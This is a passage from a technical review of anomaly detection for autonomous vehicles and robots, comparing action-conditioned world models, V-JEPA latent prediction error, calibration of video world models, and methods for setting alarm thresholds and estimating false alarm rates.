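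Sometimes the camera's own motion helps reveal an anomaly. The frame predictor in *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) relies on the large prediction error that occurs when another vehicle hits the car and spins it round. But swerving round a pothole also causes a large error, so the network needs the driver's or autopilot's actions as input to distinguish the two.

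### Conditioning on the vehicle's own actions

A network conditioned on actions forecasts what the camera will record *if* the car turns left at 20 degrees per second. Researchers usually call such a network a world model. Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, define it by three abilities. It encodes sensor data o into an internal state s, forecasts the next state given an action a, and decodes a state back into sensor data. The forecasting step draws the next state from a probability distribution:

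sₜ₊₁ ~ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

An automated car plans its steering and acceleration a few seconds ahead. Software can feed those plans into the model, step the model's state forward, decode it into predicted frames, and compare them with the frames that arrive. Bogdoll and colleagues proposed this as a concept and ran no experiment.

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tried a version on a real drone, with position and motion readings instead of images. They trained a flight controller by trial and error inside a world model, then kept the world model running during flight. At every step it forecast the next 16 steps under the controller's own actions, and the anomaly score was the average absolute difference between the forecast and the real readings. In the test, someone hit the 600-gram quadcopter with a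 broomstick as it flew round the corners of a one-metre square. The error peaked clearly because the model could not predict the sudden movement from the controller's commands, then returned to its earlier level once the drone had steadied itself.

The error on normal flight was larger and noisier than in simulation, partly because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one. In one of Domberg and Schildbach's simulations, a robot arm fetched a ball and held it in place. The error peaked at about 1.5 during the fetch and then settled near 0.4. They then tripled the gear ratio of the arm's elbow to imitate a faulty motor, and the error rose to about 1.0. A fixed threshold low enough to detect this fault would also have raised an alarm during the normal fetch, so the threshold would have to adapt to what the arm was doing.

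These experiments did not include a model without actions, so they cannot show how much the actions helped. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo trained the same network with and without the car's speed and turning rate. At 0.54 seconds ahead, the best version with these inputs scored 59.5 on Cityscapes, compared with 57.0 without them. On BDD100K, another driving dataset, it scored 45.6 with them and 45.0 without. Poles, traffic lights and traffic signs improved most, because a small shift can misplace a thin object entirely.

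Action input brings only small gains because four past frames show the car's speed and direction, which usually change little in half a second. In a synthetic test, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo made the next action differ from the previous one in 70% of cases, and action input raised the score from 60.0 to 88.0. A monitor without action input would therefore probably do well in steady driving and give most of its false alarms when the car starts to brake or turn.

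Detection also depends on whether the network receives the vehicle's measured motion or its commands. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo used the car's measured speed and turning rate. If a lorry hits the car from behind, the measured speed jumps too, so the network may predict the shifted image correctly and the error may stay low. A network that receives only throttle and steering commands has no such information about the impact, and neither did the drone's model when the broomstick struck. Commands therefore look like the better input for detecting collisions and broken actuators, although neither paper compared the two.

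### A frozen camera

Suppose a software fault freezes the camera stream of a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, so that the same image keeps arriving. This fault is equivalent to the stuck barometer, and Kabaoglu and Sariel cite earlier work that ranks stuck sensors among the hardest faults to detect.

In theory, a predictor that receives only past frames should miss a frozen video feed. The first repeated frame causes an error because the scene should have moved. But after three more, all four input frames are identical, much as they are at a red light, and the network predicts no change. The error then falls below its usual level for a moving car, so an alarm triggered by high error stays silent from then on. The error may even fall below the level for a parked car, because real images contain random noise that varies between frames.

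A predictor that also receives the car's speed should do better. At 14 metres per second, it should predict that parked cars will move towards the edges of the image. If they stay still in the image, the prediction error should recur with every frame until the car stops.

This argument is inferred from how the networks work, and the closest experiments support only part of it. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo tested nearly the reverse of a frozen camera by replacing the true speed and turning rate with zeros while the real scene kept moving. On Cityscapes the score fell from 59.5 to 42.4, close to the 40.8 for repeating the last map, so the network relied on the speed it received. On BDD100K it fell only from 45.6 to 40.7. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that wrong actions raised the error in three world models when the observed outcome stayed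 the same, although those models predict internal features rather than pixels.

The frozen camera may be harder than either test. Its identical frames indicate a standstill while the speed input indicates motion, a conflict that normal training data would rarely if ever contain. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo note that a high speed after a standstill lies partly outside what their networks learned from. A network could rely on the frames over the speed input, and the error would stay small. Engineers could test this with the fault-injection toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), which imitates a frozen stream by repeating the last healthy frame.

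A much simpler check may be enough. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes an attack in which the attacker stops a car's camera and repeatedly sends the same picture of a stop sign in its place. Because the fake frames were identical, a detector that uses the mean squared difference between frames raised an alarm for the entire attack. Like the range check on wheel speeds, this detector uses no learned model.

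### Ordinary braking

The opposite mistake is a large error on a normal event. Suppose that in a given situation the gap to the car ahead will stay at 30 metres with probability 0.9, or shrink to 20 metres with probability 0.1 because the driver brakes. If the network forecasts a gap f, its average squared error is

0.9 (30 − f)² + 0.1 (20 − f)²

Suppose the gap stays at 30 metres nine times in ten and shrinks to 20 metres when the driver brakes. The expected squared error is smallest when the forecast f is the average gap, 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 metres. Training on squared error therefore pushes the network towards 29 metres, which matches neither outcome. If the gap stays at 30 metres, the error is 1² = 1. If the driver brakes, it is 9² = 81, even though one driver in ten brakes in this situation. Averaging over possible outcomes in this way can produce a blur in a forecast image.

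If the radar briefly locks on to a different vehicle and reports 36 metres, the error is 7² = 49, which is less than the error for ordinary braking. Any threshold high enough to accept braking will also accept this fault and every other reading between 20 and 38 metres.

Liu and colleagues thought this kind of uncertainty was mostly harmless. In their small artificial dataset, a pedestrian at a crossroads may walk off in any of several directions. The PSNR dipped briefly when the pedestrian chose a direction, then recovered, but it stayed low when a truck drove into the scene. The AUROC was 0.989. That is reassuring for a surveillance camera, where an operator can wait to see whether a dip lasts. On the road, the first moment of a real emergency may be as short as a driver's routine tap on the brakes, and waiting leaves less time to act.

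The network can instead output a probability density p, and each reading x is then scored by −ln p(x). Suppose the forecast consists of two bell curves, centred at 30 metres with weight 0.9 and at 20 metres with weight 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

| Event | Gap | Squared error from 29 m | −ln p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car ahead keeps its speed | 30 m | 1 | 0.3 |
| Car ahead brakes | 20 m | 81 | 2.5 |
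| Radar locks on to another vehicle | 36 m | 49 | 72.3 |

The probability score is still higher for braking than for steady driving, but a threshold of 10 flags only the radar fault. This works only if the network has learned that drivers sometimes brake. If its forecast is a single bell curve centred on 30 metres, braking scores about 200, nearly three times as much as the fault.

Much current work on driving models deals with changes that a forecast of the scene's normal evolution doesn't explain. *EditWM* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car cutting in, and trains a second network to correct the forecast's internal features.

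### Dividing by the predicted spread

A network can express uncertainty more simply by outputting a single bell curve, that is, a forecast and a standard deviation for it. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, divide each error by that standard deviation and average over the last N steps:

e = (1/N) Σₖ |sₖ − ŝₖ| / σₖ

Here sₖ is the measured state at step k, ŝₖ the forecast and σₖ the predicted standard deviation. The same error therefore scores lower when σₖ is larger. If σₖ is 0.5 metres on an empty motorway and 3 metres in dense traffic, an error of 3 metres scores 6 on the motorway and 1 in the traffic.

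Dividing the error by the standard deviation helps less when the next reading could be either 20 or 30 metres. The best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 29 metres and a standard deviation of 3, so steady driving scores 0.33, the radar fault 2.33 and braking 3. This is the same order as with squared error. A single standard deviation can account for some situations being less predictable than others, but it cannot represent two separate possible outcomes.

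Beddow and colleagues tested their system on 240 recorded runs of a robotic crane driven by operators. In 80 runs nothing was wrong. In 40, something struck the load or its cable, and in 120 the researchers slowed one of the three motors to between 75% of normal speed and a complete stop. They had trained the network only in simulation, with randomly varied motor strengths and load weights. Its inputs were the operator's commands and the last 3.2 seconds of the crane's movement.

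AWARE combines the scaled prediction error with an estimate of the crane's hidden properties, such as motor strength. Random scores got an average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, of 0.17. With accurate position measurements, AWARE reached 0.93 and the best competing method 0.90. With much noisier measurements from cameras alone, AWARE reached 0.77 and the best competing method 0.61.

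The division contributed only a small part of this. In the version used to test it, prediction error alone reached 0.90 with the division and 0.88 without it when measurements were accurate, and 0.59 and 0.55 when they were noisy. The larger gain under noise is expected, since the network's uncertainty varies more there.

The prediction network did best when its estimate of the crane's properties stayed fixed at the normal values. When the estimate followed the crane's recent movement instead, average precision fell from 0.90 to 0.81. A network that adapts to a weak motor starts to predict that motor's movements correctly, so the error that should reveal the fault shrinks. Similarly, a frame predictor misses a frozen camera because the frozen frames become part of the history it predicts from.

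The test covered one crane, which was fixed in place. Beddow and colleagues warn that a machine that moves into new but normal conditions, such as a mobile robot on different terrain, may trigger false alarms. Cars and drones encounter such conditions on most trips.

### Eleven world models against real traffic

Scores based on probabilities and scores based on a predicted spread both depend on the network's own estimate of how uncertain the future is. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) tests how good that estimate is in eleven recent video world models. Each model generated 16 possible futures for each of 200 two-second histories from Argoverse 2, a dataset of drives in US cities. Software then measured the same quantities in the generated videos and the real one, including the gap to the car ahead after 4 seconds, the sideways position of a car in the next lane and the distance the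 camera car had travelled.

Each history has only one real future, which isn't enough to determine the true probabilities. The test therefore ranks the real outcome among 16 futures sampled from the model. If the samples follow the same distribution as reality, the real outcome is equally likely to take any of the 17 places when all are sorted by size. It will be the smallest or largest, and so fall outside the range of the samples, in 2 of 17 cases, or 11.8%.

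Every model was overconfident. The real outcome fell outside all the samples in 28% of cases for the best model, Orbis 2, and in 61% for the worst, DriveLaW-Video. In one example, chosen by the researchers to illustrate the failure, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of the 16 futures that Orbis 2 generated. Five models also had a consistent bias in the gap to the car ahead. Two placed the car too far away, and three placed it too close.

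Liu, Wu and colleagues did not test alarms, so the consequence for anomaly detection is an inference. If a monitor raised an alarm whenever a real measurement fell outside the range of the 16 sampled futures, a perfectly calibrated model would raise about 12 alarms per 100 measurements, and the tested models would raise between 28 and 61. Most of these alarms would be false, because the histories show ordinary situations such as following a car, meeting oncoming traffic and crossing a junction.

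Even the 12 are too many, but an engineer with a calibrated model could reduce them by sampling more futures. With 200 samples, the expected share outside would be 2 in 201, or 1%. In the braking example, a model that gives braking its true probability of 0.1 has a 0.9¹⁶ chance, about 19%, of leaving it out of all 16 samples, but a negligible chance of leaving it out of all 200. Drawing more samples helps the tested models less, and the gap between their results and the ideal figure widened as the number of samples grew.

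An engineer could instead widen the predicted spread. In the tested models, the average distance between two samples was only 0.36 to 0.79 times the average distance from a sample to reality, while a calibrated model's ratio would be 1. Dividing errors by the spread of the samples would therefore make normal errors look roughly 1.3 to 2.8 times too large. Raising the threshold by the same factor would correct this only if the factor were constant, and it probably isn't, since a model can predict steady cruising correctly and still leave out braking. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms during braking would then miss faults during cruising.

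Fewer false alarms alone would not prove that a model is good. Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that a forecaster that ignored the scene and drew its futures at random from the whole set of similar situations would also reach 11.8%. It would rarely raise a false alarm, but it would miss many anomalies because its range of futures would be so wide. Nine of the eleven models did better than this forecaster.

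A monitor on board a vehicle may raise fewer false alarms than these figures suggest, because it can give the model the car's planned steering and speed. The largest biases were in the camera car's own motion, and in five models the speed was already wrong within the first 0.8 seconds. None of the models received the car's future actions, and only two received its past positions. Adding the planned actions would remove much of that error, including its effect on the gap to the car ahead. The model would still have to forecast what other drivers will do without knowing their plans.

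## Prediction error in a learned representation

Camera images contain many details that no model can predict, even when nothing on the road is wrong. Raindrops land on the lens, leaves move in the wind, and earlier frames barely resolve the texture of the road ahead. Prediction error measured in pixels includes all these details, and together they can add more to the error than a small obstacle does, as the faint haze did in the reconstruction example.

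Some researchers avoid this by forecasting a description of the next frames. Suppose an encoder turned each image into two numbers: the gap to the car ahead in metres and that car's sideways position in its lane. Rain barely changes either number, so a forecast of (30, 0) can be exactly right in a downpour. If the car ahead swerves by a metre, the next image gives (30, 1), and the forecast is off by one metre in the second number. In practice, the encoder learns which numbers to produce, and training favours ones that the network can predict. The resulting list, called a learned representation, contains hundreds or thousands of numbers that mostly have no simple meaning.

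Predicting in a learned representation helps with rain, but not with the braking driver from the previous section. An encoder can drop raindrops because nothing later depends on them, but it has to keep the gap to the car ahead. Ibn Samad (2026) notes in *Latent Clarity* that even in a representation, a predictor with a single output gives roughly the average of the plausible futures, so its forecast may not match any of them.

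### How V-JEPA 2 computes the error

Yann LeCun proposed this kind of network in 2022 and called it a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), at Meta, describe a large version for video in *V-JEPA 2*. They chose not to predict pixels because a pixel forecast has to predict the position of each blade of grass in a field and each leaf on a tree.

Training cuts a video clip into blocks, each 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames deep, and hides some of them. An encoder E computes a representation of the visible part x. A predictor P then estimates the representation of the hidden blocks, whose positions Δ it receives. A second encoder, Ē, computes the representation of the whole clip y, and training reduces the difference over the hidden blocks:

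‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.

Training could bring this difference to zero by making both encoders give the same list for every clip. The error would then be useless, because it would be zero whether the road was empty or blocked by an overturned lorry. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, V-JEPA 2 does not train Ē to reduce the error, but sets Ē's weights to a slow moving average of E's weights.

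Jaiswal (2026), in *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, measured how collapse affects a detector. He trained a small JEPA on recorded positions and speeds of road users and averaged its error over each type of driving scene. With the moving average, the highest and lowest of these mean errors differed by 0.602. Without it, they differed by 0.014, so every type of scene had almost the same mean error.

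During detection, the trained networks' weights stay fixed. The encoder receives the last few frames, and the predictor estimates the representation of the next frames. When those frames arrive, Ē computes their representation. The anomaly score is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual representations. Many papers call this score "surprise".

Discarding detail can remove small things that matter. For *LeCuration*, Sengupta, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of this kind on recordings of the shooting game Counter-Strike. The real frames closest to its forecasts had the right place and camera angle but often the wrong weapon in the player's hand. The researchers think this is because the weapon covers little of the screen and players rarely switch it. A power line in front of a drone also covers few pixels and appears in few recordings, so a model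 might miss it for the same reasons.

### The claim that the error measures surprise

Developmental psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them possible events and impossible ones, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. They take longer looking at the impossible event as a sign of surprise. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, measuring prediction error instead of looking time. The videos in each pair differed only in one physical violation. On IntPhys, a set of simulated clips, the impossible video had the higher error in 98% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. On two other sets the figures were 66% and 62%. A similar network that predicts pixels did little better than networks with random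 weights. Garrido and colleagues conclude that prediction in a learned representation is enough to acquire an understanding of intuitive physics.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim for a model small enough to train on one graphics processor in a few hours. The model predicts the representation of the next frame from recent frames and an action, and it avoids collapse by pushing the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution. The paper states that its test of surprise "confirms that the model reliably detects physically implausible events". In three simulated environments, the prediction error rose significantly when an object jumped to a random place, but rose less, and not significantly, when an object suddenly changed colour. *Cambrian-S* (2025) brings this kind of error to video assistants, with a model that scores every incoming frame by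 the distance between its predicted and actual representation.

A vehicle has no second version of its own trip to compare with, so the results on pairs overstate how well the method would work on vehicles. Garrido and colleagues found the task much harder when they scored each IntPhys video by itself. The highest error in a video separated possible from impossible videos better than the average error, which depends on how complicated the scene is. For vanishing objects, if the scores are normally distributed, the published statistics imply an AUROC of about 0.66 for the average and 0.86 for the maximum.

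The maximum error can also mislead, because the error jumps when an ordinary object enters the picture. Garrido and colleagues filtered out these jumps by scoring each moment with several lengths of past video and keeping the lowest error. Such jumps would be common in dashcam video, where cars and pedestrians enter the view all the time, but keeping the lowest error might also hide a real fault.

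### A ball that stops or falls

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, November 2026) separates whether an event is physically possible from how the object moves. It uses simulated clips of a ball falling towards a small platform, which is solid in half the clips and has a gap under the ball in the other half. In each case the ball either stops at platform height or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only on the solid platform, and continuing to fall is possible only through the gap.

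They generated 256 configurations with different ball sizes, starting positions, colours and camera angles. Each configuration appeared in all four combinations and in three colourings: the original, a colour shift that lasts for the whole clip, and one that begins partway through. This gave 3,072 four-second clips. The largest V-JEPA 2 model in the study received the first second of each clip and forecast the representation of the other three. The stopping and falling clips were identical during the first second, so their forecasts were too, and any difference in error came from what the ball did next.

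The average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether it was over the gap or on the solid platform. The impossible event therefore scored 0.0069 higher than the possible one over the gap, but 0.0067 lower on the platform.

Hristov and colleagues then chose the threshold that worked best on 24 other configurations and applied it unchanged to the 256. The table gives the results for the original colours.

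| Setting | Possible event | Impossible event | False alarms | Missed violations | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solid platform | Ball stops | Ball falls through | 100% | 46% | 0.083 |
| Gap | Ball falls | Ball stops in mid-air | 38% | 1% | 0.882 |
| Both | | | 69% | 23% | 0.499 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of possible clips that pass and the share of impossible clips that raise an alarm. It was 80.7% over the gap, 27.1% on the platform and 53.9% overall, compared with 50% for guessing. With a lasting colour shift, it was 52.4%.

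Using a separate threshold for each setting would not fix the detector. The AUROC of 0.083 on the solid platform means that an ordinary landing nearly always scored higher than a ball passing through solid matter, so any threshold that catches most violations there also flags nearly every landing.

One explanation for the larger errors when a falling ball stops is that the model forecasts that the ball will keep falling. Earlier results fit this explanation. In tests by Garrido and colleagues, V-JEPA models picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs about support, where an object should fall, but did no better than untrained networks on solidity, where an object should be stopped. The falling-ball experiment did not test this explanation, and the errors could also be larger for reasons unrelated to the forecast, such as how the encoder represents a ball at rest.

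### Still frames, colours and wrong actions

The same paper tests what else affects the error. One test used 192 simulated videos of objects colliding, toppling and being pushed by water, cut into windows of 16 frames. Hristov and colleagues replaced each window with 16 copies of its first, middle or last frame. The still versions had a higher average error than the real video, and in a typical video about 84% of the windows had an error no higher than that of their still versions. About a quarter of V-JEPA 2's training samples were photographs repeated to look like video, so still clips were not new to the model.

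A pixel forecaster's error should fall when the camera freezes, as the previous section described, but this V-JEPA 2 score went up. That might help to detect a frozen stream, but the score could also go up whenever the car waits at a red light. The measurement was also not a true forecast. The encoder processed all 16 frames before the software selected the context frames, so information about the later frames could reach the predictor.

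On the same videos, shifting the colours or darkening the image throughout the window lowered the average error slightly. Changing only the last four frames had an effect too small to distinguish from zero. If a model used on the road behaved the same way, dusk could lower the score without making the road safer, though darkening every pixel by a fifth only crudely imitates dusk.

As the previous section mentioned, wrong actions raised the error in three models that receive actions, including LeWorldModel. Hristov and colleagues compared this rise with the effect of shifting the colours by 60 degrees on the colour wheel, without changing the physics, in a simulated game where an agent pushes a block. In all three models, the colour change raised the error more than reversing the action did. In DINO-WM, the colour change raised it by 0.050 and the reversed action by 0.003. In JEPA-WM, the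 rises were 0.017 and 0.003.

LeWorldModel's error also depended on the block's new colour. In 233 of 256 episodes, painting the block the agent's blue raised the error more than painting it an equally different orange. This qualifies the finding by Maes and colleagues that colour matters less than physics. A wrongly executed action may not stand out against a colour change, even though a teleporting object may well do so.

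The representation does contain some information about physics. A simple classifier trained on V-JEPA 2's representations told possible from impossible videos 58% of the time on IntPhys2, a harder set than IntPhys, and identified how Hristov and colleagues had altered the colours 98% of the time. Colour should not affect the representation, and deeper layers reduced its effect without removing it. A colour shift moved the representation by 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos in the first layer and by 8% in the last.

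### From simulated balls to vehicles

An average over all conditions can hide a detector that is useless in one of them. The 69% false alarm rate averages 38% in one setting and 100% in the other. If a car's model had the same bias towards motion continuing, its error would be higher when the car ahead stopped at a red light, as it should, than when it drove through. An engineer could detect this by measuring false alarms separately for stops, turns and steady driving.

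The experiment does not show that a monitor trained on one vehicle's normal operation would fail in this way. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video, much of it tutorials, so premise 1 (training recordings that contain normal operation and cover its variety) does not hold for any particular car or drone. A model trained on thousands of simulator clips of possible events would have seen many ordinary landings and would probably have had lower error on them. Hristov and colleagues say that their results set no general limit on anomaly detection. They tested one family of simulated scenes, with a few cameras and colours.

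Researchers have begun to train such models on driving data. *WA-JEPA* (2026) further trains V-JEPA 2 to predict future representations of the views from several car cameras, then adds the car's own actions. It uses the model to plan driving rather than to detect anomalies.

Impossible events are also an odd stand-in for what a monitor has to find. Real cars don't pass through solid walls, though a faulty sensor can make one appear to. An object that jumps from one place to another resembles the output of a radar that locks on to the wrong vehicle, so the results of Maes and colleagues on such jumps are encouraging. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) extends the test to recordings from real outdoor robots. Both models it compares reached ceiling accuracy at telling disturbed clips from plausible ones, so the paper compares them by the gap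 between their average scores for the two kinds of clip. That gap does not give the false alarm rate, which also depends on how widely the normal scores spread.

### Searching driving recordings for unusual clips

Several 2026 papers use the error to pick out interesting moments in large collections of recordings. This is easier than raising alarms on board, because a person reviews the results and a false alarm wastes a few seconds of their time.

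Jaiswal ranked 1,322 five-second scenes from nuPlan, a driving dataset, by his small model's error in forecasting the second half of each scene from the first. The model's input was the position, speed, heading and type of up to 21 road users, with no data on rain or colour. Turns across traffic scored high and following another car scored low, as he had hoped. But stopping at a traffic light with no car in front, a routine event, had the highest average score, and scenes near several pedestrians had some of the lowest.

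The dataset's labels marked 577 of the scenes, or 43.6%, as complex. The ranking reached an average precision of 0.512, compared with 0.436 for chance and 0.489 for the same network with random weights. Of the 66 highest-scoring scenes, 37 were complex with the trained network and 43 with the random one. Jaiswal attributes the random network's higher count to sampling variation and calls the error a practical proxy for complexity. The trained network's small margin in average precision is weak evidence for that claim, especially as most of the ranked scenes were in the training data.

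Sengupta and colleagues report that the error spikes when something unusual happens in their Counter-Strike recordings, such as a player taking an odd path, a cut in the recording or a collision with a wall. Accumulated forecasting errors can also cause spikes. The researchers set no threshold and measured no detection rate.

Ibn Samad's detector gets much better results from V-JEPA 2, with an AUROC of 0.899 on one-second clips of surveillance video. However, its score comes from mapping V-JEPA 2's representations to text, not from prediction error. A large extra network, trained on descriptions of labelled crimes, does the mapping, and the score rises with the danger he assigned to each category. The AUROC was 0.628 on a frame-by-frame test of full-length videos.

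*Asleep at the Wheel* (Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque, 2026) reports the most informative test on road vehicles. It kept V-JEPA 2's encoder fixed and trained a small predictor on ordinary clips from nuScenes, so at least the predictor learned from driving. The predictor estimated the representation of each complete image from a copy with half the image hidden, and the score was the angle-based distance between the estimated and true representations. In the paper's first test, the 32 clips worth reviewing came mostly from two other datasets, Waymo's and BDD100K, while all 32 routine clips came from nuScenes. Average precision was 0.89, against 0.50 for chance.

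They then took both kinds of clip from nuScenes alone, 20 worth reviewing and 63 routine. The same trained predictor's score fell to 0.29, where chance is 0.24. Training on five times as much data gave 0.28, and a predictor with random weights gave 0.30. The test is small, and averaging each pair of frames into a single vector may have hidden brief or small events. But a classifier trained with labels on the same representations reached 0.50, so the encoder had kept some relevant information that the prediction error did not reflect.

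The error had picked up the source of the video. It averaged 0.027 on nuScenes and 0.103 on the other two datasets, and it separated nuScenes from those two with an AUROC of 0.965. The datasets differ in sensor, resolution and colour grading. In terms of the five premises, the score was good at finding novel input but nearly useless at finding unusual events within familiar input. A fleet that fitted a new make of camera could expect the error to rise on every trip, even uneventful ones.

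## Setting an alarm threshold

An engineer must decide how high a model's error has to be to raise an alarm. Engineers usually have only normal recordings, so they cannot look for the threshold that best separates normal errors from abnormal ones. Instead, they commonly choose an acceptable false alarm rate and use the normal errors to calculate the threshold that should produce it.

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) set an alarm threshold for SelfOracle, a monitor for simulated cars, in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. SelfOracle is now dated, and the driving networks it monitored steered from camera images alone, round three tracks with no other traffic. It is still a good worked example because the paper gives every step from error to alarm and quantifies the results.

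### From frame errors to a threshold

SelfOracle's main version used an autoencoder to rebuild each camera image and measured the mean squared error of the copy. Something harmless, such as a reflection, can raise the error of a single frame, so the software averaged the errors of the last k frames. Suppose k is 10, the error is normally 0.038 and the threshold is 0.056. A reflection that raises one frame's error to 0.15 lifts the average only to 0.049, so there is no alarm. If the error jumps to 0.08 and stays there, the average passes the threshold at the fifth frame, a delay of half a second at ten frames per second. Results changed little for any k between 4 and 15.

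The simplest way to find a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is to sort the normal errors and take the value that 99% of them stay below. Stocco and colleagues objected that high errors are rare in normal data, so a count of them is unreliable. In a sample of 1,000 normal errors, for instance, there may be none above a value that one normal error in 2,000 exceeds, and the estimated false alarm rate for that value would be zero. They therefore fitted a smooth curve to the errors and calculated the threshold from the curve. They chose the Gamma distribution, which describes positive quantities with a long tail of high values:

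f(x) = βᵅ xᵅ⁻¹ e^(−βx) / Γ(α)

Here x is the error, α is the shape, β is the rate, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The mean is α/β and the standard deviation is √α/β.

In the paper's example, which uses a variational autoencoder, the best-fitting Gamma distribution had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392. The mean error is therefore 15/392, or 0.038, and the standard deviation is about 0.010. Under this distribution, 5% of errors exceed 0.056, 1% exceed 0.065 and 0.01% exceed 0.086. An engineer who accepts a 1% false alarm rate would set the threshold at 0.065. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would put the threshold at 0.061, which would roughly double the expected number of false alarms, because about 2% of the Gamma distribution lies above that value.

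Stocco and colleagues justify the Gamma curve by assuming that the error at each pixel is normally distributed, since a sum of squares of such errors follows a Gamma distribution, at least approximately. If the errors at n pixels were independent and had equal variance, the shape parameter would be n/2. A shape parameter of 15 would then correspond to 30 independent pixels, but a camera image has thousands of pixels, so the errors across an image evidently rise and fall together. It seems safer to treat the Gamma curve as a convenient fit to these data and to distrust it far out in the tail, where there are few errors to check it against.

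### What SelfOracle detected

The test used three driving networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, in the Udacity driving simulator. Stocco and colleagues recorded about 125,000 training images in sunshine, at up to 30 miles per hour. They then ran 72 simulations, with each network driving each of three tracks in eight conditions. One condition was sunshine, as in training. The others were a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather, and their intensity rose and fell over a minute.

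Software cut the recordings into windows of about three seconds. A window counted as abnormal if the car crashed or left the road about four seconds after the window ended, a gap meant to leave time to act. The table gives the results for the variational autoencoder across all three networks.

| | 5% setting | 1% setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | 77% | 56% |
| False alarm rate in familiar conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |
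| False alarm rate in unfamiliar conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Precision in unfamiliar conditions | 28% | 32% |

In familiar conditions, the false alarm rate at the 5% setting was close to the target. At the 1% setting it was only a fifth of the target, perhaps because averaging over frames removes the isolated high errors that make up the tail of the curve.

Another version of SelfOracle used a recurrent network that predicted each frame from the preceding frames. Its AUROC was 0.915, close to the autoencoder's 0.924, but at the 5% setting it detected only 10% of the coming misbehaviours. A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but the threshold calculated from normal data may not be a good one.

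Performance fell only slightly when the alarm had to come up to six seconds before a crash. Stocco and colleagues had not expected this and attributed it to the gradually worsening weather. The error may therefore have reflected bad weather more than an approaching crash.

Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, built a successor in the same simulator, with alarms that slowed the car, braked it or switched off the autopilot. The best versions predicted 93% of misbehaviours for Chauffeur, 83% for DAVE-2 and 80% for Epoch.

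### When almost everything is normal

An hour of driving contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a false alarm rate of 4.6% means about 55 false alarms an hour, or one every 65 seconds. That rate is for sunshine, the condition most familiar to the autoencoder. At the 11.9% rate for unfamiliar conditions, there would be about 143 an hour.

Precision again depends on how rare abnormal windows are. If d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and p the share of windows that are abnormal, then

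precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose one window in 10,000 is abnormal, which is about one every eight hours of driving. At the 5% setting, 10,000 windows produce on average 0.77 correct alarms and 460 false ones, so about one alarm in 600 is correct. At the 1% setting, about one in 40 is correct. Precision was much higher in the experiment, at 28%, because about one window in 17 was abnormal in the bad-weather runs.

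A rate of one in 10,000 is also too high for serious events. At 30 miles per hour, Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag opened is about one in 140 million windows. Minor problems are much more common, but nearly all the data a monitor receives from a reliable car would still be normal.

For half the alarms to be correct when one window in 10,000 is abnormal, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 13,000 windows, or one every 11 hours. An engineer could raise the threshold until the Gamma curve predicted this rate, but Stocco and colleagues report that the detection rate also came close to zero when the false alarm rate was set below 1%.

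A false alarm percentage doesn't show how often false alarms will occur, because that also depends on how often the software checks the error. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes an attack detector with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. Its data come in 10-second steps, so this is about one false alarm every three hours. The same rate would produce one every 50 minutes with three-second windows, and one every 100 seconds if the software checked ten camera frames a second and treated each as a separate decision.

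*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead counts false alarms per minute and merges consecutive alarms into one event. At one false alarm every two minutes, its best monitor missed about half of the collision episodes. At one every 30 seconds, it detected between 71% and 84% of them. The paper does not report detection at one false alarm an hour, because its test data contain only 50 minutes of driving.

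More data would be needed even if no false alarm occurred. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to about 5% when λT is 3. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per hour therefore takes three hours without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one in 11 hours takes about 33.

### Ranking the error

A conformal threshold requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The engineer computes the network's errors on a calibration set of normal recordings held out from training. The software then ranks each new error among the calibration errors.

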